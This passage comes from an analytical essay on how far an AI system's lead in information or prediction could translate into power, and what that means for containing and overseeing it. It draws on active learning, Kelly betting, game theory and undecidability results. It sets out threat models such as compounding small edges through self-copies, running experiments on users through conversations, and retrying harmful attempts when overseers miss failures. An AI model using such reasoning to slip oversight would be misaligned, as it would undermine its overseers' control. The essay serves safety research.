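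Extra computing therefore matters most when the data or the rules already determine the answer, the computing needed to find it grows slowly enough with the size of the problem, and the overseers haven't had the time or the method to find it. Mathematics meets these conditions, as does searching for flaws in a program whose code both sides can read. Extra computing stops helping on the problems in the last row once they are too large for either side, and on any problem when little remains to be learned from the data, as with the last 700 passes through the text in *q0*.

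## When the learner chooses its own data

The cap on the lead assumes a fixed body of data, such as coin flips already recorded. A scientist who can choose what to observe next can learn more, and so can an AI system that can question people, order laboratory tests or try things out on the internet. Such a learner still can't extract more information than its data contain, but it can collect more informative data.

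### Ten tests instead of thousands

Suppose an engineer wants to know how hot a rubber seal can get before it leaks. Temperature is scaled from 0 to 1, and every seal holds below some unknown boundary and leaks above it. The engineer wants to find the boundary to within 0.001.

If the engineer has only records of seals tested at random temperatures, the only two that matter are the hottest seal that held and the coolest that leaked. The best guess is halfway between their temperatures. After $n$ random tests, the chance that this guess is off by more than 0.001 is about $e^{-0.002n}$, so being 99% sure takes about 2,300 tests.

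An engineer who can choose the temperatures starts at 0.5. If that seal leaks, the next test is at 0.25, and if it holds, at 0.75. Each test halves the range in which the boundary can lie, so ten tests leave a range 1/1,024 wide. This is active learning, in which the learner chooses its own observations or experiments. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) shows that, for this kind of boundary, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ random tests but only $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ chosen ones. To place the boundary to within a millionth, the engineer would need 20 chosen tests or 2.3 million random ones.

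The random tests are wasteful because the engineer could have predicted most of the results. After 1,000 of them, only about one new test in 500 falls in the range that is still uncertain. A test in the middle of that range has two equally likely results, so it yields a full bit.

Active learning has a data limit too. With $k$ yes-or-no tests, a learner can tell apart at most $2^k$ cases. Covering the scale to within 0.001 takes 500 cases, so no learner, however intelligent, can guarantee that accuracy with fewer than nine tests.

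An overseer with 20 random records would typically be off by about 0.025, while an AI system that had chosen 20 tests would be off by less than a millionth. But an overseer with access to the test bench could choose tests just as well, because halving a range doesn't take great intelligence. The AI system's entire lead comes from the overseer's worse data, the part of the bound written earlier as $D_O - D_A$.

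### Where choosing stops helping

How much the learner gains by choosing its own tests depends on the shape of the problem. Suppose the seal leaks only within a band of temperatures that covers 0.1% of the scale and could be anywhere. Dasgupta shows that choosing hardly helps in this case. If the scale has 1,000 possible bands, a test that finds no leak rules out only one of them, so the learner needs about 500 tests for an even chance of finding the right one. If the band instead covers a tenth of the scale, about ten random tests will hit it, and repeatedly halving the remaining range then finds each edge in about ten more.

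The kind of question the learner can ask also matters. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) shows that, for bands on a line, asking for a counterexample to a rule can be exponentially more powerful than asking about chosen points. A learner who proposes "the seal never leaks" and gets back one temperature at which it does leak can skip the 500 tests, but someone has to know that temperature already.

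Noise also reduces the gain, by an amount that depends on where the noise is. If every test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, the engineer can repeat each of the ten tests seven times and use the majority result. The chance that all ten majority results are right is about 97%. This takes 70 tests, still far fewer than 2,300.

It is worse if the results become more random close to the boundary, as they would if some seals were slightly stronger than others. Castro and Nowak (2008), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, describe this with a number $\kappa$. When $\kappa$ is 1, the chance of a leak jumps at the boundary. When it is 2, the chance passes through 50% in a straight line, and for higher values it flattens out near 50%. For $\kappa$ above 1, the excess error after $n$ labels falls no faster than

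$$n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa-2)} \text{ with chosen labels}, \qquad n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa-1)} \text{ with random ones.}$$

The table gives the number of labels needed for an excess error of 0.001, leaving out constant factors.

| Chance of a leak near the boundary | Random labels | Chosen labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps ($\kappa = 1$) | 1,000 | Tens |
| Crosses 50% in a straight line ($\kappa = 2$) | 32,000 | 1,000 |
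| Flattens near 50% ($\kappa = 3$) | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Almost completely flat ($\kappa \to \infty$) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Castro and Nowak think the second row is probably the most common in practice, because errors in measuring the temperature would smooth out any jump. Choosing the data then saves a factor of about 32, which is large but far smaller than the saving without noise. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) proves that active learners gain nothing in some commonly studied settings where both answers can be equally good for some cases.

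A learner can recover the large gain if it may decline to answer, because most of the difficulty comes from cases near the boundary, where even a perfect predictor does little better than guessing. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives an efficient method that needs exponentially fewer labels than passive learning when the learner can abstain on such cases and each abstention is penalized slightly less than a random guess. An engineer who only has to certify seals as safe or unsafe could abstain by sending the borderline ones back.

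*Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming* (Raginsky and Rakhlin, 2010) extends Fano's inequality to learners that choose each query based on earlier answers. In its introductory example, a learner searches for the bottom of a valley whose shape it knows but whose position it doesn't. Each query returns the height and slope at one point. A single query is enough if there is no noise, but with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, getting within a height $\varepsilon$ of the bottom takes on the order of $\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ queries, however the learner chooses them. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001, that is about 1,000 queries. Many search methods also face diminishing returns because the signal weakens relative to the noise as they approach the optimum.

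### Which variable is the cause

For some questions, passive data are useless in any quantity. Suppose two variables $X$ and $Y$ each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and one of them causes the other. Either

$$Y = 0.6X + \text{noise} \qquad \text{or} \qquad X = 0.6Y + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is normally distributed with variance 0.64. Both equations produce exactly the same bell-shaped cloud of points, with a correlation of 0.6. The total variation distance between the two hypotheses is zero, so the lowest possible error is 50%, whether the learner has a hundred observations or a hundred trillion.

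Now suppose someone forces $X$ to equal 2. The average of $Y$ rises to 1.2 if $X$ causes $Y$, but $Y$ is unaffected if $Y$ causes $X$. An experiment with 20 trials distinguishes the two cases with an error well below 1%.

Passive data are not always this unhelpful. If the noise isn't normally distributed, the shape of the cloud can reveal the direction, and so can knowing which variable changed first. But the example shows that a lead can be as large as 50% against 0% and stay there for ever if only one side can intervene. That side may well be the overseers. (A written report of somebody else's experiment is nearly as good as running it, and AI systems have read a great many such reports.)

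Larger systems need surprisingly few experiments. In 2005, Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines worked out how many experiments it takes to find every causal relation among $N$ variables. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, the worst case takes $N-1$ experiments. If each can randomise any number at once, about $\log_2 N + 1$ are enough. For 1,024 variables, that reduces the worst case from 1,023 experiments to about 11.

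Eleven experiments are enough because ten binary digits can give every variable a different number. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomises every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in some digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and leaves the other alone, which shows the direction of any link between them. The eleventh experiment only observes the undisturbed system, to show which variables are linked. The count assumes no hidden causes or feedback loops, and enough trials in each experiment to remove all statistical doubt. None of these assumptions holds in a living cell or an economy, and nobody can randomise half the variables there at once.

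### From knowing to steering

An AI system can also act in order to change the world, and its ability to do that has limits of its own. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described one in 1956, which he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose a random disturbance turns a dial to one of eight positions, and a regulator tries to correct it but can only leave the dial alone or turn it by four places. The regulator can confine the dial to four positions but never to fewer. In bits,

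$$H(\text{outcome}) \ge H(\text{disturbance}) - H(\text{response}),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Here the disturbance has three bits and the response one, so at least two bits of uncertainty remain. (The law applies when different disturbances would lead to different outcomes if the response stayed the same.) A superintelligence with the same two responses could do no better than a simple machine.

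A regulator also has to know which response to use. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare a controller that acts blindly with one that observes the system first. Let $\Delta H$ be the reduction in the system's entropy, $X$ its state and $C$ the state of the controller. Then

$$\Delta H_{\text{observing}} \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;C).$$

Each bit of information that the controller gathers can therefore reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than blind action could.

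Their simplest example works like a coin under a cup. The controller wants heads and may turn the coin over or leave it. Turning over a random coin without looking leaves it random. A controller that looks gains one bit and can always get heads, which reduces the entropy by one bit. If it misreads the coin 10% of the time, it gains 0.53 bits and gets heads 90% of the time, which reduces the entropy by 0.53 bits. But a controller that could pick up the coin and put it down heads up wouldn't need to look. The value of information therefore depends on which actions are available.

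The theorem also gives the minimum information needed to control a chaotic system. If uncertainty doubles at every step and the available actions can't shrink it, the controller needs at least one new bit per step to hold the system in place. In the simplified pinball game, where errors grow at least fivefold with each bounce, it would need about 2.3 bits per bounce. That is a modest amount, so a player who could see the ball and keep nudging it might play on long after the twelfth bounce.

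The original theorem covers a single observation followed by a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes a similar result for repeated actions on physical systems, and *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) describes an extension to measures of success other than entropy.

### What a password is worth

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether a small advantage in information can have only small effects, as a limit of one bit per bit seems to imply. He gave an agent a randomly chosen goal and measured its "bits of optimisation" by how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome. An agent that can bring about any of 1,024 outcomes at will has 10 bits. Wentworth conjectured that each extra bit the agent observes would add at most one bit of optimisation.

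The conjecture is false. Suppose a machine carries out any million-bit instruction, but only if it comes with the right 50-bit password. An agent that knows the password has a million bits of optimisation, while one that has to guess succeeds about once in $10^{15}$ tries and so has about a billionth of a bit. Even one observed bit can make a large difference. If the machine carries out only even-numbered instructions on some days and only odd-numbered ones on others, knowing which kind of day it is raises the agent's optimisation from roughly 500,000 bits to 999,999.

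This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because entropy measures only how uncertain the outcome is. The machine almost certainly does nothing without the password, and is certain to do what the agent wants with it. The entropy is nearly the same in both cases, even though the password makes a large difference to what the machine does.

A follow-up forum post from April 2023, *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, examines whether the laws of physics would rule out such locks. It describes a toy world made of a string of bits whose rules never destroy information, as also seems true of physical laws, and finds that locks are still possible. But the agent also has to know the rules. Written out in full, they contain more bits than the agent gains, although regular rules can be compressed into a short description. A commenter similarly argued that a stolen 40-bit login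 for a top player's account in an online game is worth a lot only to a thief who already knows how to play.

A short secret is also useful only if something already exists for it to unlock. People have created many such things, including bank accounts, safes and password-protected administrator accounts, so a lead of a few dozen bits can matter more than a lead of a million bits about the weather. Measuring the lead by prediction error would not show which bits matter more.

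### How fast the world answers

Many people who expect AI to become very capable, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, think that the need to run experiments will hold it back. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He asks how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence, by analogy with the returns to land and labour in economics, and lists five factors that limit it.

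| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | Laboratory methods that replace live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories of particles | A bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies orbiting one another | Very little |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials | Better trial systems, or new jurisdictions |
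| Physical laws | The speed of light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these factors to slow AI down a lot at first but less over time, because intelligence can find ways around most of them. He thinks about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes, and the time spent on experiments can't account for all of that delay.

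He has kept to this view. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* reports that he thinks it can. In a 2026 interview with the journalist Ross Douthat, he doubted that a godlike machine would do much better than 100 million geniuses on some problems in biology, because "at some level you just have to try things". The forum thread *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes the interview.

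Simple arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose people take ten years to develop a new drug, spending four years thinking and six waiting for results from cells, animals and patients. An AI system that thinks 100 times as fast would cut the four years to about two weeks, but the drug would still take just over six years. A tenfold speed-up, to one year, would also require cutting the waiting to less than a sixth of its original length.

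Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put more weight on the risks experiments pose to other people. They contrast AlphaZero's few hours of self-play with self-driving cars, which improved through a similar cycle of practice and better data. The cars took more than two decades because mediocre self-driving cars could not safely practise on public roads in large numbers. They expect the same constraint in drug testing and economic policy, where societies "probably will not (and should not)" allow experiments to multiply quickly. Much useful knowledge also exists only inside particular organisations, so an AI system might have to learn it separately in each one.

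Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, makes a similar case about medicine, where she expects regulation and clinical trials to matter more than ever. She was not convinced when someone from an AI laboratory told her that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive", presumably enough to change the regulations too.

These arguments mix natural limits, such as how fast a cell divides, with human constraints, such as laws on clinical trials, which slow down only those who obey them or are forced to. Amodei acknowledges the difference. He writes that a well-aligned AI would not want to break such rules, and he told Douthat that an AI with no concern for people could go to Mars and build its own society there. His maximum pace assumes that things are done humanely. Human constraints slow down an AI system that its overseers can't trust only to the extent that someone enforces them.

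### Fewer experiments, and more at once

Timothy B. Lee argued in 2023 that people who fear superintelligence neglect trial and error. His Understanding AI essay, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials for his light bulb filament. Nick Bostrom told Lee that a smarter designer would need fewer trials because it could choose designs that work however the uncertain details turn out, like Lego bricks that click into place without measurement.

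Both could be right, depending on the problem. If nothing connects the 1,600 materials, the search resembles the hunt for a narrow band of leaks, and a genius would also have to try hundreds of materials. If a theory let each test rule out half of the remaining materials, 11 tests would be enough. A superintelligence would presumably find more such theories than Edison did, but no one can say in advance how many exist.

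Simulation can also replace some experiments. One commenter on the Amodei thread pointed out that our best laws of physics fit on a postcard, so in principle an experiment on anything they cover only saves computation. Others replied that the laws don't specify the starting conditions, so nobody could deduce from them what a dog is. Simulating a whole animal atom by atom is far out of reach, but a rough simulation can still help by ruling out candidates. If one had correctly rejected 99% of Edison's materials, he would have had 16 left to test.

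The third way to save time is to run experiments in parallel. Suppose each test of a seal takes a month. Halving the range ten times takes ten months if the engineer runs one test at a time, but testing several temperatures at once narrows the range faster.

| Tests at once | Rounds | Total tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 months |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 5 months |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 2 months |
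| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 1 month |

All four plans narrow the range to 1/1,024 of the scale. Going from ten months to five takes only five extra tests, but going from two months to one requires 961 more. No plan can take less than a month, because each test lasts that long. An AI system with a large enough laboratory could therefore be much faster than its overseers without being any better at choosing tests.

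Automated laboratories already work this way. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to look for cheaper ways to make proteins outside living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and lowered the cost by about 40%. People would have struggled to plan and run that many tests by hand. But these reactions are quick, cheap and harmless, which is true of few of the experiments that Amodei, Teslo, and Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

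A discovery from September 2026 shows that AI can still need experiments. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that about 950 AI agents, working mostly on their own, searched a huge DNA database and found a system of enzymes that resembles CRISPR. People could have searched the same stored data. But Anthropic's experts don't know what the system does, so it is unclear whether it will be useful. More reading might suggest possibilities, but someone will probably have to make the enzymes and test them.

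Once a learner can act, how much it can learn depends on how many experiments it can run, how long they take and what kinds it may try. If an AI system may run $k$ experiments a month and each result carries at most $b$ bits, it can add at most $kb$ bits a month to what it already has. Overseers control $k$ in their own laboratory, but they have much less control over it when the system deals with the public, because any conversation can serve as an experiment. A chatbot that has a million conversations a day could use one wording in half of them and another in the rest, and by evening reliably detect a difference of half a percentage point in how often people agreed with the chatbot. A salesperson who meets ten customers a day would need about 270 years to collect as much data.

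## What a limited lead means for containment

A cap on the lead concerns errors, while containment concerns harm. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with three premises:

1. The AI system's lead in prediction is small.
2. A small lead in prediction gives only a small lead in outcomes, such as money, computing power or influence.
3. Overseers can contain a system whose lead in outcomes is small.

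The first premise holds for some tasks, such as predicting deaths from an insurer's records, but not for others, such as finding proofs. Even if it held for every task, the conclusion would also depend on the other two premises, which both have large exceptions.

### How a small edge grows

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before anyone else hears them. The teams are equally good, so the gambler can bet at even odds. But the wire is noisy, and each result comes through correctly with probability $q$ and wrongly with probability $p = 1-q$.

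Staking everything on every game gives the highest average winnings, but the first wrong result ruins the gambler. If $q$ is 0.54, the gambler survives ten games about once in 474 tries. Kelly's gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction $\ell$ of the current capital each time. After $W$ wins and $L$ losses, the capital has changed by a factor of

$$(1+\ell)^W (1-\ell)^L.$$

In the long run a share $q$ of the bets win, so the number of doublings per bet is

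$$G = q\log_2(1+\ell) + p\log_2(1-\ell).$$

This is largest when $q/(1+\ell) = p/(1-\ell)$, which gives $\ell = q - p$. A gambler who is right 54% of the time should therefore stake 8%, and the growth rate becomes

$$G = 1 + q\log_2 q + p\log_2 p \approx 0.0046.$$

At that rate the capital doubles about every 216 bets. The table shows the median result, which Ziemba (2016) notes that Kelly's method maximises.

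| Independent bets | Median capital, as a multiple of the start | Chance of ending with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 52% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 82 trillion | under 0.01% |

This edge is tiny by forecasting standards. Answering 54% or 46% instead of 50% lowers the Brier score by 0.0016, less than a tenth of the smallest of Alexander's three estimates of how much forecasters could improve on betting markets.

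The growth rate also equals the number of bits of information each message carries about the result. A perfect wire carries one bit per game, so the bettor's money doubles every game. More generally, if a bettor who knows the true probabilities bets against someone whose odds match their own beliefs, the bettor's money doubles once for each bit of the bettor's lead in log loss.

The guarantee for Bayesian overseers limits an AI system's advantage but still allows an enormous gain. An overseer who gives the truth a weight of one in a million can lose at most 20 bits in total. If the overseer accepted bets at the odds they thought fair, an AI system that knew the truth could double its money once for each bit, multiplying it up to a millionfold.

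### What stops the growth

Kelly's formula assumes many independent bets. After only ten, the gambler is slightly more likely to be behind than ahead. A thousand decisions that all depend on one judgement, such as whether a certain technology will work, amount to little more than one bet.

A modest charge can wipe out the edge. If a winning bet returned 1.85 times the stake instead of twice, a gambler who was right 54% of the time would get back an average of 99.9 pence per pound staked, so Kelly's rule would be not to bet.

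Overconfidence also reduces returns. Ziemba warns that the method is very sensitive to errors in estimating the edge. A gambler who stakes 8% but is right only 52% of the time typically makes no money, and one with no edge typically loses 96% of the capital over 1,000 bets.

The most useful limit for overseers is on the size of the stakes. Kelly considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, so his gains add up instead of compounding. If he wins 54% of his bets, he gains an average of eight cents a week, or $80 after 1,000 weeks (about 19 years). Overseers can impose similar terms by preventing a system from carrying money, computing power or access rights from one task to the next.

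Opponents can also adapt. Kelly points out that when odds are too generous, the extra betting tends to bring them down. *Optimal Online Bookmaking for Any Number of Outcomes* (2025) analyses a game in which the bookmaker changes the odds as bets arrive. But an opponent who judges only by wins and losses adapts slowly. Telling a bettor who wins 54% of the time from a lucky guesser is the two-coin problem again, and after 1,000 bets the best possible test is still wrong about 10% of the time. By then the skilled bettor typically has 25 times the original capital.

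Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, tested a small edge against real bookmakers. They relied on the bookmakers' own odds and did not try to forecast football better than the bookmakers did. They averaged the odds of up to 32 bookmakers, converted the average into a probability, subtracted 0.05 as a safety margin, and looked for any bookmaker whose odds were better than the result justified. If the average odds implied a 50% chance, for example, they bet when someone offered more than $1/0.45$, or about 2.22 times the stake.

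In a simulation covering ten years and 479,440 games, this rule selected 56,435 bets and returned 3.5% on the money staked. Betting at random on the best available odds lost 3.3%. The profit came from whichever bookmaker's odds were furthest from the group's, so the second premise can fail even when the bettor predicts no better than the group. Overseers who work separately are similarly exposed to the worst judgement among them, however good their average judgement is.

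The strategy also made a profit with real money. But within a few weeks some bookmakers began to limit the stakes they accepted, and Kaunitz and colleagues had to stop. Because every bet needed their consent, the bookmakers were able to contain an opponent they had not out-predicted, which supports the third premise.

### More decisions at the same skill

An AI system can also gain more from an advantage by making more decisions. Two of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence do not require better judgement on any single question. Barak and Edelman compare "speed superintelligence" to a faster processor and "collective superintelligence" to many processors working in parallel.

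Someone who finds one bet a day and is right 54% of the time needs almost three years to make 1,000 bets. A system with the same accuracy that works 100 times as fast needs ten days, if opportunities to bet arise that quickly.

A system can grow its capital faster by copying itself. Suppose 1,000 copies each bet a thousandth of the system's capital on a different game at the same time. Their good and bad luck largely cancel out, so together they can stake everything and gain about 8% a round. They reach the 25-fold gain in about 42 rounds, where a single bettor needs 1,000. If all the copies bet on the same game, they do no better than a single bettor, and copies that share blind spots fall somewhere in between.

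A cap on the lead per decision does not limit the number of decisions. Overseers have to limit that number separately, for example by controlling how much computing power a system can use.

### When failures cost nothing

The third premise depends on what happens after an attempt to cause harm fails. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and overseers notice a failed attempt and shut the system down with probability $c$. If neither happens, the system tries again. The chance that it eventually succeeds is

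$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,c}.$$

Let $s$ be one in a thousand. If overseers catch half of the failures, the system eventually succeeds 0.2% of the time. If they catch 1%, it succeeds 9% of the time, and if they catch none, it is certain to succeed eventually. Doubling $s$ roughly doubles the first figure to 0.4%, so a modest improvement in the system's skill matters much less than whether anyone acts on the failures.

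The formula assumes that attempts are independent and unlimited. A real system might have few chances, which would help the overseers, but it might also learn from each failure, which would hurt them. Some harms also need only one success. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay argues similarly that even if elaborate long-range plans usually gain little, an AI system has to find only one that gains a lot.

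### Games in which nobody can get ahead

In some situations, superior intelligence cannot produce a better outcome. A person who plays noughts and crosses perfectly never loses, whoever the opponent is. Perfect play can be worked out in advance because there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares. Working backwards from the finished games, one can mark every position as a win, a loss or a draw, and the empty board is a draw.

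Game theorists call this kind of guarantee "minimax" too, but it differs from the minimax risk in statistics. Let $u(a,b)$ be the overseer's result when the overseer follows strategy $a$ and the opponent follows $b$. The best result the overseer can guarantee is

$$\max_a \min_b u(a,b).$$

In statistics, the unknown truth takes the opponent's place, and nobody chooses it to defeat the learner. The minimax risk is a lower bound on the worst-case error of every method, so it doesn't protect the overseer against a better learner. In a game, a minimax strategy guarantees one player a minimum result against every opponent, so an overseer who has such a strategy doesn't need to know how intelligent the opponent is.

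A perfect strategy helps only if someone can find it. Chess has one in principle, but nobody has been able to compute it. Tools can help people find perfect strategies for more games, however. In 2007, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that draughts on a 64-square board ends in a draw under perfect play. Someone with their program can secure that draw against a superintelligence.

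### Narrow and rich domains

Yudkowsky contrasts narrow domains, such as noughts and crosses, with rich ones. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich relative to human intelligence to the extent that its possibilities are too many and too irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and what people know of its workings doesn't let them easily rule out particular events.

The same game may or may not limit a player's advantage, depending on whether players can act outside its rules. *Logical game* describes a universe containing only a chessboard and two players, where the rules of chess are the laws of physics. In the real world, a player could also bribe the opponent or rearrange the pieces while nobody was looking. *Rich domain* therefore ranks real-world noughts and crosses as richer than the purely logical version of Go. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* acknowledges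 that a perfect player can only draw at noughts and crosses against someone who knows the game, but adds that every game and every computer is part of a far more complicated world.

So a contained system's domain is narrow only if its overseers make it narrow, which depends on what they do with its outputs. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a proposal to let a system answer only yes or no. Ten such answers allow 1,024 combinations. If the overseers decide beforehand how they will respond to each combination, and every response is acceptable even if all the answers are lies, they have a guarantee like the one in noughts and crosses. For instance, they might use the answers to choose among suppliers they have already approved.

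If overseers use the same ten answers to choose an untested drug, the channel is just as small, but they are acting in a domain as complex as human biology. With more answers, they also can't check every combination, since 100 yes-or-no answers allow about $10^{30}$. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the most secure arrangement, at the other extreme, could make the system useless.

Even in a rich domain, some goals are unattainable. Many of the domain's possibilities depend on chaotic processes that nobody can steer, and overseers can sometimes defeat an opponent's plans without listing them. If a safe is empty, for example, a thief can't steal anything from it, however he opens it. A bound like this, which covers every strategy at once, is much more valuable to overseers than an estimate of the system's lead.

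### Withholding data and equipping people

Benthall argues that data and hardware limit intelligence. He suggests that regulators of general-purpose computing hardware and data storage may therefore matter more than the people who design algorithms.

When the two sides have different data, the cap on the lead includes $D_O - D_A$, the difference between their data limits. Withholding data from the AI system raises $D_A$, which lowers the cap. If the overseer counts all 100 flips of one of the two coins and the system gets only 25 of them, the overseer errs 31% of the time and the system, however intelligent, errs at least 40% of the time, which puts the overseer ahead by at least nine points.

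Withholding data works best for information that overseers create and can keep secret, such as the date of an inspection or the details of a monitoring system. It also works for new observations, if overseers control the laboratory. It works badly for public knowledge that a system has already learned, and it is less effective against a system that learns efficiently, because such a system needs less data. In mathematics, where the axioms are enough to derive the results, there may be no data worth withholding. Withholding data does not reduce $E_O - D_O$, the overseers' own failure to use the data they have. It can also make a system less useful, since one that has never seen medical data will be of little help to doctors.

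Benthall's other way to contain a system is to restrict its computing power. This reduces the number of copies that can run, the speed of each copy and the amount of searching it can do, whatever the system's lead per decision. It can therefore help even in fields like mathematics, where withholding data may not.

Barak and Edelman would instead lower $E_O$ by giving people AI tools built for short tasks. They think safety research has focused too much on giving AI systems the right aims and too little on prevention and deterrence. Their main example of prevention is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. AI tools could help people verify far more software than they can today, and the verified software would also protect against human criminals.

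A proof of this kind covers every input, including inputs chosen by a superior opponent, so it can turn part of a rich domain into something like a solved game. But it covers only the properties in the specification and assumes that the hardware works as described. Better tools for finding flaws help both attackers and defenders, as the attack on HAWK showed. Defenders gain more from them if they can find and repair the flaws before the software goes into use.

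### Deciding which programs are harmful

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containment is mathematically impossible, regardless of the size of the superintelligence's lead. They consider a procedure that would always finish and correctly report whether running any given program on any given input would harm people.

Suppose a procedure could tell whether any given program would cause harm. For any program $T$ that runs in isolation and therefore can't hurt anyone, we could write a second program that runs $T$ and then does something harmful. The second program causes harm exactly when $T$ finishes, so applying the procedure to it would reveal whether $T$ finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so the supposed procedure can't exist.

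The proof is correct, but it applies regardless of the overseer's intelligence, so a superintelligent overseer couldn't write the procedure either.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that engineers deal with particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

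Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and they think restricted systems could not help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. CSER answers that engineers could build a highly capable system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The two sides therefore disagree about how useful a restricted system would be, and the theorem doesn't settle that.

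Overseers also don't have to classify every program correctly. They can refuse to run any program that comes without a proof of safety. This policy will reject some harmless programs, but it doesn't require a way to recognise every harmful one. The theorem rules out a test that admits all the harmless programs and none of the harmful ones, but it allows a test whose only mistakes are rejecting harmless programs.

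Limiting how long programs may run removes the logical obstacle but can leave a practical one. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) points out that if a system always halts, whether it is aligned becomes decidable, though the answer may still be no. Deciding it could take far too long. A system that accepts 1,000-bit inputs has about $10^{301}$ possible inputs, so nobody could test them all. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) combines the two obstacles and concludes that no verifier can be infallible, complete and tractable at once; the cautious guard gives up completeness.

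Even *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that such results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. It focuses on certifying systems for open-ended use. For those systems, the harder problem may be specifying what a proof should establish. Engineers can state precisely that a program must never write to a certain file, but nobody knows how to write "harms no one" as a formula.

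Developers are still far from proofs of either kind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes structured safety arguments for individual training runs but calls fully rigorous ones an "aspirational north star". In October, OpenAI ended internet access for its most advanced models during training after a series of incidents, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies doubted whether their strongest internal models could be released safely.

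## What a limited lead means for oversight

Overseers can know less than the system they oversee and still check its answers, if checking an answer takes less work than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, even when nobody could have found the two numbers from the third. Checking this year's AI-assisted mathematical proofs by computer also took far less work than finding them. In such cases a large lead is harmless, at least as far as the truth of the answer goes. But a system with no lead can still make claims that its overseers cannot check.

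### Checking a learned rule

Suppose an AI system proposes a supposedly perfect rule for predicting which parts in a factory will fail. If the rule gets 459 fresh cases in a row right, the overseers can be 99% confident that its error rate is below 1%, however complicated it is. Learning the rule could take far more data. If it belongs to a class with a VC dimension of a million, a learner needs at least three million observations to reach the same accuracy with the same confidence. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) points out that the gap between the data needed for learning and for checking has no upper limit when some rule in the class is perfect.

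Noise makes checking harder. Overseers can still measure the proposed rule's error with little data. If the error is 15%, about 5,000 fresh cases will determine it to within a percentage point. But 15% might be the best that any rule in the class can do, or another rule might have an error of only 5%. To find out, overseers need to know something about every rule in the class at once. They can ignore this if they only want a rule that is good enough, but it matters if they suspect that the system has withheld a better one.

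Goldwasser and colleagues solve the problem for rules made of cut-offs, such as the temperature above which a rubber seal leaks. The AI system has to supply a certificate along with its rule. For example, it might report that the seal leaked below 40 degrees in 6% of all tests and held above 60 degrees in another 6%. The overseers only have to check these two figures. If both are right, every cut-off errs on at least 6% of tests, because a cut-off at 40 degrees or higher gets all of those leaks wrong, and a lower one gets all the seals that held above 60 degrees wrong.

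The certificate can understate the lowest possible error by a factor of two. If the best cut-off errs on 12% of tests, the system may be able to prove only that every cut-off errs on at least 6%. The protocol therefore guarantees only that the rule's error is at most about twice the lowest possible.

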